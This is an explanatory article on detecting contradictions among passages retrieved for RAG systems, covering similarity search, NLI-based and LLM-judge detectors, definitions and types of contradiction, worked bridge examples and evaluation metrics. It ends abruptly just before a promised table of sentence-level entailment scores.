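# Detecting contradictions between retrieved passages, and why matching entities and keywords is a poor signal of conflict

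## Retrieved passages that disagree

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents outside its training data. Given a question, software searches a collection for passages, each from a sentence to a page long, and gives them to the model with the question. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, and RAG has since become the default way to connect a model to private files or recent news, as Tang, Li and colleagues recount in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026). The documents come from different authors and years, and they sometimes disagree.

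Contradiction detection means judging whether two passages make claims about the same thing that cannot both be true. The simplest detectors use only surface features of the text. Entity matching flags a conflict when passages about one subject give different names, dates or numbers. Keyword matching flags a conflict when passages share topic words and one of them contains a cue such as "not" or "never". Both methods can fail. Entity matching can flag a conflict between passages that give a town's population as 1,200 in 2010 and 1,400 in 2020, although both figures can be correct. Both methods can miss the conflict between "the bridge stayed open all winter" and "the bridge closed in January", because the sentences contain no negation or differing numbers.

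### From documents to an answer

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides a RAG system into an offline phase, which prepares the documents, and an online phase, which runs for every question. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a fairly typical system for PDF files.

Their software first extracts the text and splits it at sentence boundaries into chunks of at most 1,000 characters. A search needs units of a workable size, but splitting the text removes context. A simpler method, which splits after a fixed number of words or word fragments, can break off in the middle of a thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends small overlaps between neighbouring chunks for this reason. Lost context can also make passages seem to disagree when they don't. In *DRAGged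 into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and got short extracts with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events in the company's history.

The next step is indexing. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Many systems also keep a keyword index, which is used to score chunks by the exact words they share with a query. BM25 is the standard formula for this. Vector search can match paraphrases, but the keyword index is more reliable for rare strings such as product codes and proper names.

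The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the software looks for the chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Zahweh and colleagues' system takes the 20 most similar chunks. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and the candidates together, then reorders them, and the system keeps the top five. The software pastes those five into a prompt with the question, and a language model (GPT-4o-mini in this case) writes the answer.

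No step in this basic chain checks whether the five chunks are compatible. In newer agentic systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Passages then arrive in several batches, and a later passage may contradict something the model has already used.

### Why similarity search lets contradictions through

An organisation may revise its policy documents every year and keep the old files, so that the old rule on remote work allows two days a week and the new one allows three. The two rules use nearly the same words, so both lie close to any question about remote work. Kim and colleagues note that chunks close together in the vector space tend to be retrieved together, so the model is likely to receive both versions. Zahweh and colleagues tested a similar situation by uploading 100 documents in both an original version and a version with some answers altered,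 then asking 200 questions about the altered passages. For 134 of the questions, the top five chunks contained both versions. In a medical example, where more is at stake, *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a query about vitamin D that retrieves a 2010 guideline of 400 IU and a 2020 guideline of 600–800 IU.

A better embedding model would not remove the difficulty, because cosine similarity cannot express contradiction. *SparseCL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument, and *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) illustrates it with three sentences. The first gives a town 1,200 residents in 2010, the second paraphrases the first, and the third gives the town 1,400 residents in 2010. Suppose an embedding model placed contradicting sentences close together, so that closeness meant contradiction. The first sentence and its paraphrase both contradict the third, so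 both would have to lie close to it. They would then also lie close to each other, because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.95 with a third must have a cosine of at least 0.805 with one another. The measure would therefore mark the first sentence and its paraphrase as contradictory, even though they agree.

Banerjee and Usbeck also tested cosine similarity on real text. They collected pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, paraphrased each sentence by machine-translating it into German and back, and used the paraphrase as a query. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for only 1.2% of the test queries, so sorting by similarity is not a way to find contradictions. The set-up favours the agreeing sentence, since the query is a rewording of it. An ordinary search would probably still return both sentences, because they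 are nearly identical.

One response is to add a keyword filter. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), which deals with biomedical questions, fetches 1,000 documents by BM25 and keeps only sentences that match one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of". A classifier then judges the remaining sentences. The filter discards any contradiction without a negation word, and in some kinds of text that would be nearly all of them. In Banerjee and Usbeck's test queries, which are based on encyclopaedia edits, the conflict came from a changed number in 61% of cases, a changed name in 21%, and an added or removed negation in 1%. Explicit negation may well be more common in clinical abstracts, so the filter may do better there than these shares suggest.

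### Conflict with another passage, conflict with memory

A retrieved passage can disagree with another passage, which *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls an inter-context conflict, or with what the model learned in training, which it calls a context-memory conflict. The survey also covers intra-memory conflict, in which a model gives different answers to rewordings of the same question. Later work such as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the same terms. If five retrieved articles all name a company's new chief executive but the model learned her predecessor's name in training, the articles conflict with the model's memory but not with one another.

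Context-memory conflicts and contradictions between passages call for different tests. To find context-memory conflicts, Wang and colleagues ask the model the same question with and without the passages and compare the answers. On a sample of 100 questions, this method was right 81% of the time. It doesn't test whether the passages agree with each other. Its results also apply only to the model tested, since another model may have learned something different, whereas a contradiction between two passages doesn't depend on which model reads them.

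Research on the two problems nonetheless shares data. Wang and colleagues trained their detector for contradictory passages on a collection that other researchers had built to study context-memory conflict. They paired passages that supported opposite answers to the same question. Opposite answers are a reasonable stand-in for contradiction, though nobody had labelled each pair for whether its passages contradicted each other.

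### Where a detector can sit

A system can first check for contradictions when someone adds a document to the collection, and Zahweh and colleagues put their main check there. For each new chunk, their software finds the 30 nearest stored chunks and discards those from the same file and those with a cosine similarity below 0.55. It passes each remaining pair to an LLM judge, a language model instructed to decide whether two texts conflict. If the judge finds a conflict, the new chunk stays out until a person decides which text to keep, or to keep both. This comparison happens only once, however many questions follow. But the questions aren't known yet, so the judge has to consider every claim in the chunk. The approach also doesn't help a system that searches the open web, where nobody admits the pages one by one.

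A detector can also work after retrieval. Zahweh and colleagues' system has a second judge that compares the top five chunks and attaches a warning to the answer. If Wang and colleagues' system finds a conflict, it ranks the sources by date or credibility, or sets out the different opinions, before the model writes anything. Checking at this stage requires fewer comparisons because the question is known, but the user has to wait while it runs.

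The third place to detect conflicts is within generation. Cattan and colleagues prompted models to reason about possible conflicts while composing their answers. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) scores this ability from the answer alone, and a model gets the point only if it states that its sources contradict each other and describes how. It gets no credit for silently adopting one source or for inventing a reason that makes both right. Other work examines the model's internal activations. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a probe, a small classifier on those activations, to separate aligned from conflicting statements before the model answers. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) applies a probe to each token, or word fragment, as the model produces it. Prompting adds little machinery, but if the answer mentions no conflict, an operator can't tell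 whether the model found none or found one and left it out.

### What a detector has to answer

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested models on three separate tasks using a set of retrieved documents: deciding whether the set contains a contradiction, naming its type, and listing the documents involved. The first task is the easiest to score because the answer is yes or no, but a model can get it right for the wrong reason. If it wrongly judges that two compatible documents contradict each other, and a real contradiction is elsewhere in the set, its "yes" still counts as correct.

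Researchers classify contradictions in different ways. Gokul and colleagues classify them by whether they occur within one document, between two, or among three. Cattan and colleagues classify them by cause, because the proper answer depends on it. For example, the answer should follow the newest source when counts of known exoplanets differ because some are old, but it should report the disagreement when researchers are divided over whether fasting helps people with diabetes. Expert annotators applied this scheme to search results for 458 queries and found 62 conflicts due to outdated information and only 5 due to misinformation. The team had picked queries prone to conflict, so these counts do not show how common either type is in ordinary searches.

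Many detectors classify a pair of texts using the labels of natural-language inference (NLI), the task of determining how one text bears on another. Suppose the first text is "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010". The label is entailment if the second text follows from the first, as "The town had more than a thousand residents in 2010" does. It is contradiction if the second text cannot be true when the first is, as with "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010". It is neutral if the first text neither implies the second nor rules it out, as with "The town had 1,400 residents in 2020".

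### How the comparisons multiply

Checking every pair among n passages takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 5 passages need 10 and 20 need 190. Gokul and colleagues consider this unfeasible for a practical system because of the delay and cost. Some contradictions also appear only when three or more passages are read together. For example, one passage might say the Smiths go somewhere tropical every winter, another that they ski every winter, and a third that they take one holiday a year, always in winter. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Checking every group of three among 20 passages would take 1,140 comparisons.

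Wang and colleagues paid $34 to have GPT-4o-mini judge 5,000 pairs. At that rate, a question with 10 pairs would cost 6.8 cents, and one with 190 pairs would cost about $1.29. They cut the cost by 62% by using a small classifier to classify 73% of the pairs and sending only the doubtful ones to the language model, but accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.8%.

Checking a whole collection requires a stricter filter. The 860 chunks in Zahweh and colleagues' test could form 369,370 pairs, of which 617 reached the judge. The filter lost only one of the 211 conflicting chunks, but those chunks were close copies of each other with a name, date or number swapped, which makes them easy for a similarity threshold to catch. Only 84.2% of a set of independently worded, contradicting Wikipedia passages cleared the same threshold, so about one contradiction in six would never have reached the judge.

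Gokul and colleagues avoided pairs altogether and put all the documents into one prompt. How well that worked depends on which score one reads.

### Scoring a detector

The 617 pairs from Zahweh and colleagues' test divide as follows.

| | Judge flagged a conflict | Judge flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pair really conflicts | 174 | 47 |
| Pair does not conflict | 9 | 387 |

Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really conflict, here 174 of 183, or 95.1%. Recall is the share of real conflicts that the detector flags, here 174 of 221, or 78.7%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 86.1%. It stays closer to the lower of the two, so a detector needs both to be high to get a high F1. Accuracy is less useful because a detector that never flagged anything would still score 64% on these pairs.

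Precision also depends on the mix of pairs being compared. It falls when real conflicts are rare and rises when the harmless pairs are easy to dismiss. Of the 396 harmless pairs in this test, 333 were near-duplicates of unchanged text, and the judge wrongly flagged 5 of them. It wrongly flagged 4 of the other 63, a rate about four times as high.

In Gokul and colleagues' one-prompt test, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, found 30% of the contradictions (its recall), and 90% of those it reported were real (its precision). Asking it to reason step by step raised recall to 57%.

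All these figures describe a detector at one setting. Many detectors output a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a pair counts as a conflict. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the share of harmless pairs wrongly flagged, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen conflicting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three conflicting pairs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless pairs score 0.6 and 0.2. The conflicting pair scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

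Zahweh and colleagues had their judge output a confidence score with each verdict and planned to accept any conflict verdict that scored above 0.40. In two tests on sentence pairs, every conflict verdict scored between 0.85 and 0.99, so the threshold never changed a decision.

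## What makes two passages contradict each other

In strict logic, two statements contradict each other if no possible situation makes both of them true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, found this definition too narrow for practical use. Their example is "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". These sentences don't contradict each other under the strict definition, because each person could have sold a boat to the other, but most readers would suspect that one sentence has the names reversed. They therefore count two texts as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to both be true.

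A longer paper by de Marneffe, also called *Finding contradictions in text*, includes its instructions for annotators. They are to imagine that the two passages come from separate documents written at about the same time, and ask whether it is very unlikely that both are true. They should also be able to name the basis of the contradiction. In one pair, one text reports that Shapour Bakhtiar and his secretary were found with their throats cut in August 1991, and the other that Bakhtiar died in 1989. Both could be true only if nobody found the bodies for more than a year and a half, so the pair counts as a contradiction. Another pair describes a suicide bombing at a police station in Mosul and a car bomb outside a police station south of Baghdad. The reports look alike but could easily describe two attacks, so the pair doesn't count.

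The looser definition is closer to how people read, but "extremely unlikely" has no numerical threshold, and the labels aren't always consistent. Under the instructions, a report of at least 28 deaths in a ferry accident contradicts a report of 100 or more, although a toll of 100 satisfies both. A detector that gets the arithmetic right can therefore still disagree with the annotators. The group's own software, by contrast, treats "over 100" and "200" as compatible.

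### Kinds of contradiction

De Marneffe and colleagues also collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and other sources and sorted them by what produces the clash.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number or date | An explosion killed more than 50 civilians / 28 confirmed dead so far | 29.0% |
| Choice of words | A commission found that a former minister did nothing wrong / The commission accuses her | 21.4% |
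| Negation | Juries and not judges must impose a death sentence / Only judges can impose it | 17.6% |
| World knowledge | Microsoft Israel, one of the company's first foreign branches, dates from 1989 / Microsoft dates from 1989 | 13.0% |
| Antonyms | Capital punishment is a catalyst for crime / It is a deterrent | 9.2% |
| Factive or modal words | The bombers had not managed to enter the embassy / They entered it | 6.9% |
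| Structure | Santer succeeded Delors / Delors succeeded Santer | 3.1% |

A factive word, in the broad sense of the term, indicates whether something happened. "Bill forgot to take his wallet" contradicts "Bill took his wallet", even though neither sentence contains "not". Modal words such as "may" and "can" express what is possible.

They call numbers, negation and antonyms the easy types, because software can often catch them without understanding the whole sentence. These types make up about 56% of the collected contradictions but only 33% of those in a set of sentence pairs written to test inference, where contradictions that depend on world knowledge or structure were far more common. The shares depend heavily on where the text comes from. Negation accounts for 17.6% of the collected contradictions, but Banerjee and Usbeck found only 1% among Wikipedia edits.

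The harder types show why matching names and numbers is not enough. The sentences about Santer and Delors contain the same two names and the same verb. The Microsoft sentences give the same year, which makes them contradictory because a company must exist before it can open a foreign branch.

### What the reader has to know

Neither Microsoft sentence rules out the other by itself. The contradiction depends on a fact about companies that appears in neither text. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It’s a Contradiction—No, it’s Not*, put this into a formula. Call the two texts T and H, and write ⊨ for "entails", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". A direct contradiction holds when T ⊨ ¬H. In other cases T and H are consistent by themselves, and the contradiction arises only with a body of background knowledge K:

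((K ∧ T) ⊨ ¬H) ∨ ((K ∧ H) ⊨ ¬T)

In classical logic the two halves of the formula are equivalent, because each holds exactly when K, T and H cannot all be true. The formula also requires K to be consistent with T and with H separately. If K rules out T, then K and T together entail every statement, and T would "contradict" every other passage. A passage with a factual error conflicts with K, which is a different problem from contradicting another passage.

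"Mozart was born in Salzburg" contradicts "Mozart was born in Vienna", but "Mozart visited Salzburg" is compatible with "Mozart visited Vienna", even though the grammar is the same in both pairs. To find the contradiction, a system must know that both sentences refer to the same Mozart, that a person has only one birthplace, and that Salzburg and Vienna don't overlap. A relation that allows only one value per subject, such as place of birth, is called functional. In symbols, R is functional if R(x, y₁) ∧ R(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂ for every subject x.

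Many facts change, so it helps to add a time to this notation. Let R(x, y, t) mean that subject x has value y for relation R at time t. Suppose T is R(x, y₁, t) and H is R(x, y₂, t). If R is functional at any one time, T and H together imply that y₁ = y₂. If K also contains the fact that y₁ and y₂ cannot both apply, then T and H cannot both be true. The argument uses five conditions, and it fails if any of them is missing:

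- Both claims concern the same entity. Birth years of 1827 and 1878 for "John Sutherland" may belong to a grandfather and his grandson.
- Both concern the same relation. Martin Luther King was murdered in 1968, and James Earl Ray was sentenced for the murder in 1969. The years differ because the events do.
- Both concern the same time and scope. An unemployment rate of 4% for a country is compatible with 7% for one of its regions.
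- The relation allows one value. Mozart could visit any number of cities.
- The values exclude each other. Renal failure and kidney failure are the same cause of death, and a person born in Salzburg was also born in Austria.

Failures of the last condition are easy to overlook because the strings do differ. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) lists rounding and translation among the differences that its software wrongly flagged. One case was a Japanese album that appears as both "DoriMusu 1" and "Dreams 1".

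Two claims can contradict each other even if the relation isn't functional, as long as one denies the other. "Mozart never visited Vienna" contradicts "Mozart visited Vienna", even though a person can visit many cities. The claims must still share a subject and relation. Aristotle made this point in *Sophistical Refutations*, where he wrote that to refute is to contradict the same attribute, "not merely the name, but the reality".

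Zahweh and colleagues turned such a list into instructions for the LLM judge that checks passages after retrieval. It may report a conflict only if the two texts share an entity, a time period and an attribute and give mutually exclusive values. They expected this to make it stricter than their other judge, whose prompt is less rigid, but it wasn't, and on one set of sentence pairs it flagged 49% of the neutral ones. Recall also fell from 86% to 52% when the incoming passage grew from one claim to six, because the judge based its verdict on a single pair of claims. The conditions apply to pairs of claims, whereas two passages contradict each other if any claim in one contradicts any claim in the other.

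### The same-event assumption

Two passages contradict each other only if they concern the same entity or event, which is often impossible to check from the texts alone. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The NLI label is contradiction if the sentences describe the same sinking and neutral if they describe different ones.

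Dataset builders must decide whether annotators should assume that the two passages in a pair describe the same event, and always or never assuming this causes problems. If annotators never assume a shared event, they will find contradictions only between universal statements. If they always assume one, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event cannot be both.

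Bowman and colleagues avoided the problem by using photographs. They showed workers a photo's caption, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", a suitable false caption was "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs can't be doing both in one photo. The resulting collection, SNLI, has about 570,000 sentence pairs, and its successor MultiNLI extended the approach to other kinds of writing. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced MultiNLI, reports that annotators agreed with one another nearly as often as they had on SNLI, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

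High agreement shows that annotators all assume the two sentences describe the same photograph, but that assumption may not suit passages from a search engine. All five SNLI annotators labelled "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road" as a contradiction. Two retrieved passages with those sentences would almost certainly describe different drivers.

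Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, call the assumption reference determinacy and tested what happens without it. They paired claims with Wikipedia sentences from a keyword search and labelled 1,143 pairs by hand. Only 66 were contradictions. A T5-large classifier trained on five NLI datasets found 92% of them, but only 16% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions were correct. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, reached 37% precision and 59% recall with eight worked examples in its prompt. The test was deliberately hard, because every sentence came from a page other than the one known to settle the claim, and another classifier had already labelled every pair as entailment or contradiction. Precision would probably be higher on ordinary search results, but the same type of error can be expected when a search returns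 passages about similar events.

Chen and colleagues also added a fourth label, "ambiguous", which they gave to 135 pairs. In one pair, the claim dates Sabbir Khan's debut as a director to 2001, and the Wikipedia sentence dates "his directorial debut" to 2009 without naming the director. Splitting documents into chunks can easily separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. A detector with only the three standard labels has to apply one of them anyway, and one trained on photo captions will tend to label the pair as if "his" referred to Khan.

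De Marneffe and colleagues prefer that annotators assume matching descriptions refer to the same thing unless something suggests otherwise, and that they consider how often such events occur. If one text places President Kennedy's assassination in Texas and another in Washington, they contradict each other, because he could be assassinated only once. But bombings in Iraq were so frequent at the time that two reports with different locations probably described different attacks. The background knowledge K therefore has to include rough frequencies as well as facts.

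### A worked example

Consider three invented passages about one bridge.

P1: "The Harwick Bridge opened to traffic in May 1932."

P2: "Completed in 1931, Harwick's river crossing carried its first cars the following spring."

P3: "Cars first crossed the Harwick Bridge after the Second World War."

Software that compares names and dates would flag P1 and P2 as a conflict, because one contains the year 1932 and the other 1931, and they use different names for the bridge. But builders completed the bridge in 1931 and it opened in 1932, so the two years belong to different relations. P2 says only that the bridge opened "the following spring", which means spring 1932 and includes May, so the passages agree about the opening.

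P1 and P3 show fewer surface signs of conflict. They use the same name for the bridge, and P3 contains no year to compare with 1932 and no "not" or "never". To find the contradiction, a reader has to know that the war ended in 1945 and that a bridge open to traffic in 1932 would have carried cars long before then. The second point is very probable but not certain, because the bridge could have opened only to trams and pedestrians, so P1 and P3 contradict each other under the looser definition but not under the strict one. P2 and P3 contradict each other more clearly because both concern the first cars, although the reader still has to recognise that the river crossing is the bridge.

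Two more invented sentences complete the possible combinations.

| | The passages contradict each other | The passages agree |
|---|---|---|
| Names, dates or numbers clash on the surface | P1 and "The Harwick Bridge opened to traffic in May 1934" | P1 and P2 |
| Nothing clashes on the surface | P1 and P3 | P1 and "Traffic began using the Harwick Bridge in May 1932" |

A surface mismatch is neither necessary for a contradiction, as P1 and P3 show, nor sufficient for one, as P1 and P2 show. Ritter and colleagues collected apparent contradictions from the web and found that most were consistent, which suggests that a mismatch is also a weak clue in real text.

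### Contradictions that need three documents

Suppose a search about the town of Harwick returns three passages. The first says the bridge opened in 1932, the second says the railway station opened in 1936, and the third says the bridge and the station opened on the same day. Any two of these passages are compatible, but all three cannot be true, because the bridge would have had to open in both 1932 and 1936.

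Gokul and colleagues call this a conditional contradiction, in which one statement s_r makes two others, s_p and s_q, mutually exclusive, although no direct contradiction exists beforehand. They write it as s_r ⇒ (s_p ⊕ s_q), where ⊕ is "exclusive or". Read literally, the formula is a little too strong, because exclusive or requires exactly one of the two statements to be true, while a contradiction only requires that they can't both be true. If the bridge and the station both opened in 1940, for example, the dates 1932 and 1936 would both be wrong.

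In Ritter and colleagues' formula, the third document supplies part of K, so the number of documents needed depends partly on what the reader already knows. An LLM judge whose training data included the station's opening date could find the contradiction from P1 and the "same day" passage alone, but a judge without that knowledge would need all three documents.

A contradiction can also involve more than three passages. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) defines a set of statements as inconsistent if any two or more of its members are jointly inconsistent. To locate the conflict, *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a group of claims that cannot all be true but becomes consistent when any one of them is removed. P1 and the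 two station passages form such a group.

He and colleagues prove that a set of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair in it agrees, and they liken the construction to colouring a map with too few colours. For example, three ferries are in port at noon, and the port has two berths, each of which can hold several ferries. One claim puts ferries A and B at different berths, another does the same for B and C, and a third for A and C. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. With four ferries and three berths, the contradiction requires six claims, and dropping any one of them removes it. They also describe a chain of yes-or-no facts in which each claim specifies whether one fact matches the next, and a final claim specifies that the first and last facts match. Reversing any single link switches the whole set between consistent and inconsistent, so checking a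 few claims at a time can't determine whether the set is consistent.

### Outdated facts, partial answers and opinions

Researchers generally agree that "born in Salzburg" and "born in Vienna" conflict when said of the same person, but they disagree about whether passages conflict if they differ because one is older, because each answers part of the question, or because their writers hold different views. Cattan and colleagues' five-category taxonomy has a separate category for each of these cases. Their annotators consider whether the search results give the same answer and, if not, whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers.

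"No conflict" covers answers that match apart from wording or detail, such as "Wednesday 10th April 1912" and "April 1912" for the day the Titanic set sail. A page about the ship's arrival in Ireland on 11 April doesn't conflict with them, because it answers a different question. "Complementary information" means that the answers differ but are compatible. In a police context, for example, "CI" can stand for confidential informant or circle inspector.

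Answers in the other three categories are incompatible. "Conflicting opinions or research outcomes" includes disputes over whether people are fundamentally good or evil. "Outdated information" includes pages that put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 or 38, depending on when they appeared. "Misinformation" means that at least one source is probably wrong. For example, one page gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of a season of *Prison Break*, but the season ended that day.

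Cattan and colleagues report that 297 of their 458 queries, or 65%, had conflicting results, but they count complementary answers as conflicts. By their own definition, one person could accept every answer in 115 of those cases. Without those 115 queries, the share falls to 40%. The wider count makes sense for writing answers, since a system has to combine complementary sources instead of repeating one of them, but it would be misleading as a count of contradictions.

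Outdated facts are less clear-cut. A page that gives the number of countries as 35 and a later page that gives it as 38 could both have been right when they were published, so they don't meet the condition that both passages describe the same time. If the pages are undated, a reader will take both numbers as current, and the pages then contradict each other. Semnani and colleagues, who search Wikipedia for errors, treat a comparison of facts from different periods as a false alarm. Wang and colleagues, who want a RAG system to pick the right answer, list "temporal" differences as a type of conflict between documents, alongside factual ones and differences of opinion.

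When passages report what people believe or say, definitions of contradiction differ on whether to compare the reports or their content. Semnani and colleagues regard "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" as consistent, because both can be true descriptions of what people believe. De Marneffe and colleagues would mark a similar pair as a contradiction. In one of their examples, eyewitnesses said that Jean Charles de Menezes had jumped over the turnstile at a London Underground station in 2005, while leaked documents suggested that he walked in casually. Both reports may be accurate as reports, but he can't have entered in both ways. De Marneffe and colleagues wanted to draw attention to differing accounts, whereas Semnani and colleagues wanted to find statements that an editor should correct. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), which deals with political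 statements, places inconsistency on a scale, with contradiction as a strong form, and allows two statements to be inconsistent even if both are true.

Even the taxonomy does not clearly separate complementary answers from conflicting opinions. Cattan and colleagues class "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" as complementary because the answer depends on the city. They class the question about fasting and diabetes as conflicting opinions or research, although that answer could also depend on the patient. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, found the same difficulty with Jev 1.13, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. When they asked whether all the search results for a query could be correct, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.81 for complementary answers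 and 0.69 for conflicting opinions. Asking whether the topic was contested separated the two categories much better, with an AUROC of 0.83.

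## How detectors reach a verdict

The detectors that use the least compute compare a few strings from each passage. Detectors that prompt a large language model to judge the full passages use the most, and smaller neural networks trained on labelled pairs of texts fall in between. The Harwick passages are useful for checking all of these methods, because P1 and P2 agree despite their different years, while P1 and P3 contradict each other even though their names and numbers don't clash.

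### Surface rules

Entity matching usually takes three steps. First, a named-entity recogniser, a small model that labels names, places, dates and quantities, lists the entities in each passage. The software then aligns the lists by name, so that it compares only passages about the same subject. Finally, it flags a conflict if entries of the same type differ.

For P1 and P2, the verdict depends on the alignment. A rule that requires identical names would never compare "the Harwick Bridge" with "Harwick's river crossing", so it would raise no false alarm here but would miss any real contradiction between passages worded like these. A looser rule that accepts the shared word "Harwick" would compare 1932 with 1931 and flag a conflict. Both rules, as well as keyword matching, would miss the conflict between P1 and P3.

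*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested a rule of this kind among several methods for checking news summaries against the original articles. The rule flagged any summary that named a person, place or organisation the article didn't mention. Its balanced accuracy over six datasets was 56.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that a detector passes and the share of inconsistent ones that it flags. The rule was also by far the fastest method, at 55,900 documents a minute on one graphics processor. A summary with an unsupported name doesn't necessarily contradict the article, so these results are only indirect evidence about retrieved passages.

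Another surface method extracts an answer from each passage and compares the answers as strings. A RAG system can use the user's question. For "When did the Harwick Bridge open to traffic?", the answers might be "May 1932", "the following spring" and "after the Second World War". All three strings differ, so the method would correctly flag P1 and P3 but also wrongly flag P1 and P2. Software that checks summaries has no user question, so it first generates questions from one or both texts. QuestEval, which does this, reached 69.4% in the same test but processed only 23 documents a minute. Any method based on questions also misses disagreements that its questions don't cover.

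### Embedding classifiers

Cosine similarity can't express contradiction, but a network trained on labelled pairs can use the same vectors in other ways. Wang and colleagues join the user's question to each passage and turn each combination into a vector of 384 numbers. If u and v are the vectors for two passages, the input to their network is

f = [u; v; |u − v|; u ⊙ v]

The semicolons mean that the four parts are joined end to end. |u − v| is the absolute difference at each position, and u ⊙ v is the product at each position. With u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the difference is (0.2, 0.2) and the product is (0.48, 0.48), so f has eight numbers. With full-size vectors, f has 1,536. Two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, reduce f to two scores, one for conflict and one for no conflict.

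For vectors of length 1, the entries of u ⊙ v sum to the cosine similarity, which counts every position equally. The network can learn that some positions matter more than others, and that a difference in one position matters only when another has a certain value. Wang and colleagues trained the network on 2,400 pairs and left the embedding model unchanged, so the classifier runs on an ordinary processor.

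The drawback is that the embedding model compresses each passage before anything compares the two. If changing 1932 to 1934 barely moves the vector, the network has very little evidence of the conflict. P1 and P3 would be harder still, because their vectors would have to preserve both the year and the approximate date of the war in a form that lets the network relate them.

### Natural-language inference

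An NLI cross-encoder takes both texts as a single input, so each word in one text can affect how the model represents each word in the other. This allows it to relate "1932" directly to "after the Second World War". The model produces a score s for each of the three labels, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(contradiction) = exp(s_c) / (exp(s_e) + exp(s_n) + exp(s_c))

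Here e, n and c stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn against treating these scores as true probabilities, especially for text unlike the training data. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean the label is right nine times out of ten.

Software still needs a rule for turning three numbers into a yes or no. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, compared two:

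- **Highest of three:** flag a conflict if p(contradiction) is greater than both p(entailment) and p(neutral).
- **Contradiction over entailment:** flag a conflict if p(contradiction) is greater than p(entailment), whatever the neutral score.

Suppose a model scores P1 and P3 at 0.35 for contradiction, 0.55 for neutral and 0.10 for entailment. The first rule would miss the conflict and the second would catch it. But the second rule would also flag two unrelated passages with scores of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, because the contradiction score is still higher than the entailment score.

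In Cheng and colleagues' test, both texts in a pair always answered the same question, so unrelated pairs were rare. Switching the larger of their two NLI models from the first rule to the second raised recall on short texts from 72% to 92% and lowered precision from 97% to 86%. Precision could fall much further on ordinary search results, where many pairs are unrelated.

Whichever rule they use, cross-encoders trained on photo captions tend to treat two similar events as the same event. They can also learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating "not" with contradiction.

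### Long passages and sentence pairs

Most NLI training examples are short. In the five datasets that Schuster and colleagues used, the first text averages between 17 and 80 tokens and the second between 10 and 18. Retrieved passages are often several times longer. Their model handled a long first text as long as the second was short, but its performance dropped sharply near its 512-token input limit, beyond which the software cuts the text off. A long second text lowered performance more generally, probably because it makes several claims and the model gives them all one label.

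In an example from Laban and colleagues, an NLI model gave a three-sentence summary an entailment score of 0.91 against the whole article, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. To fix this, they split both texts into sentences and scored every pair. The article has four sentences (D1 to D4), and the entailment scores are as follows.

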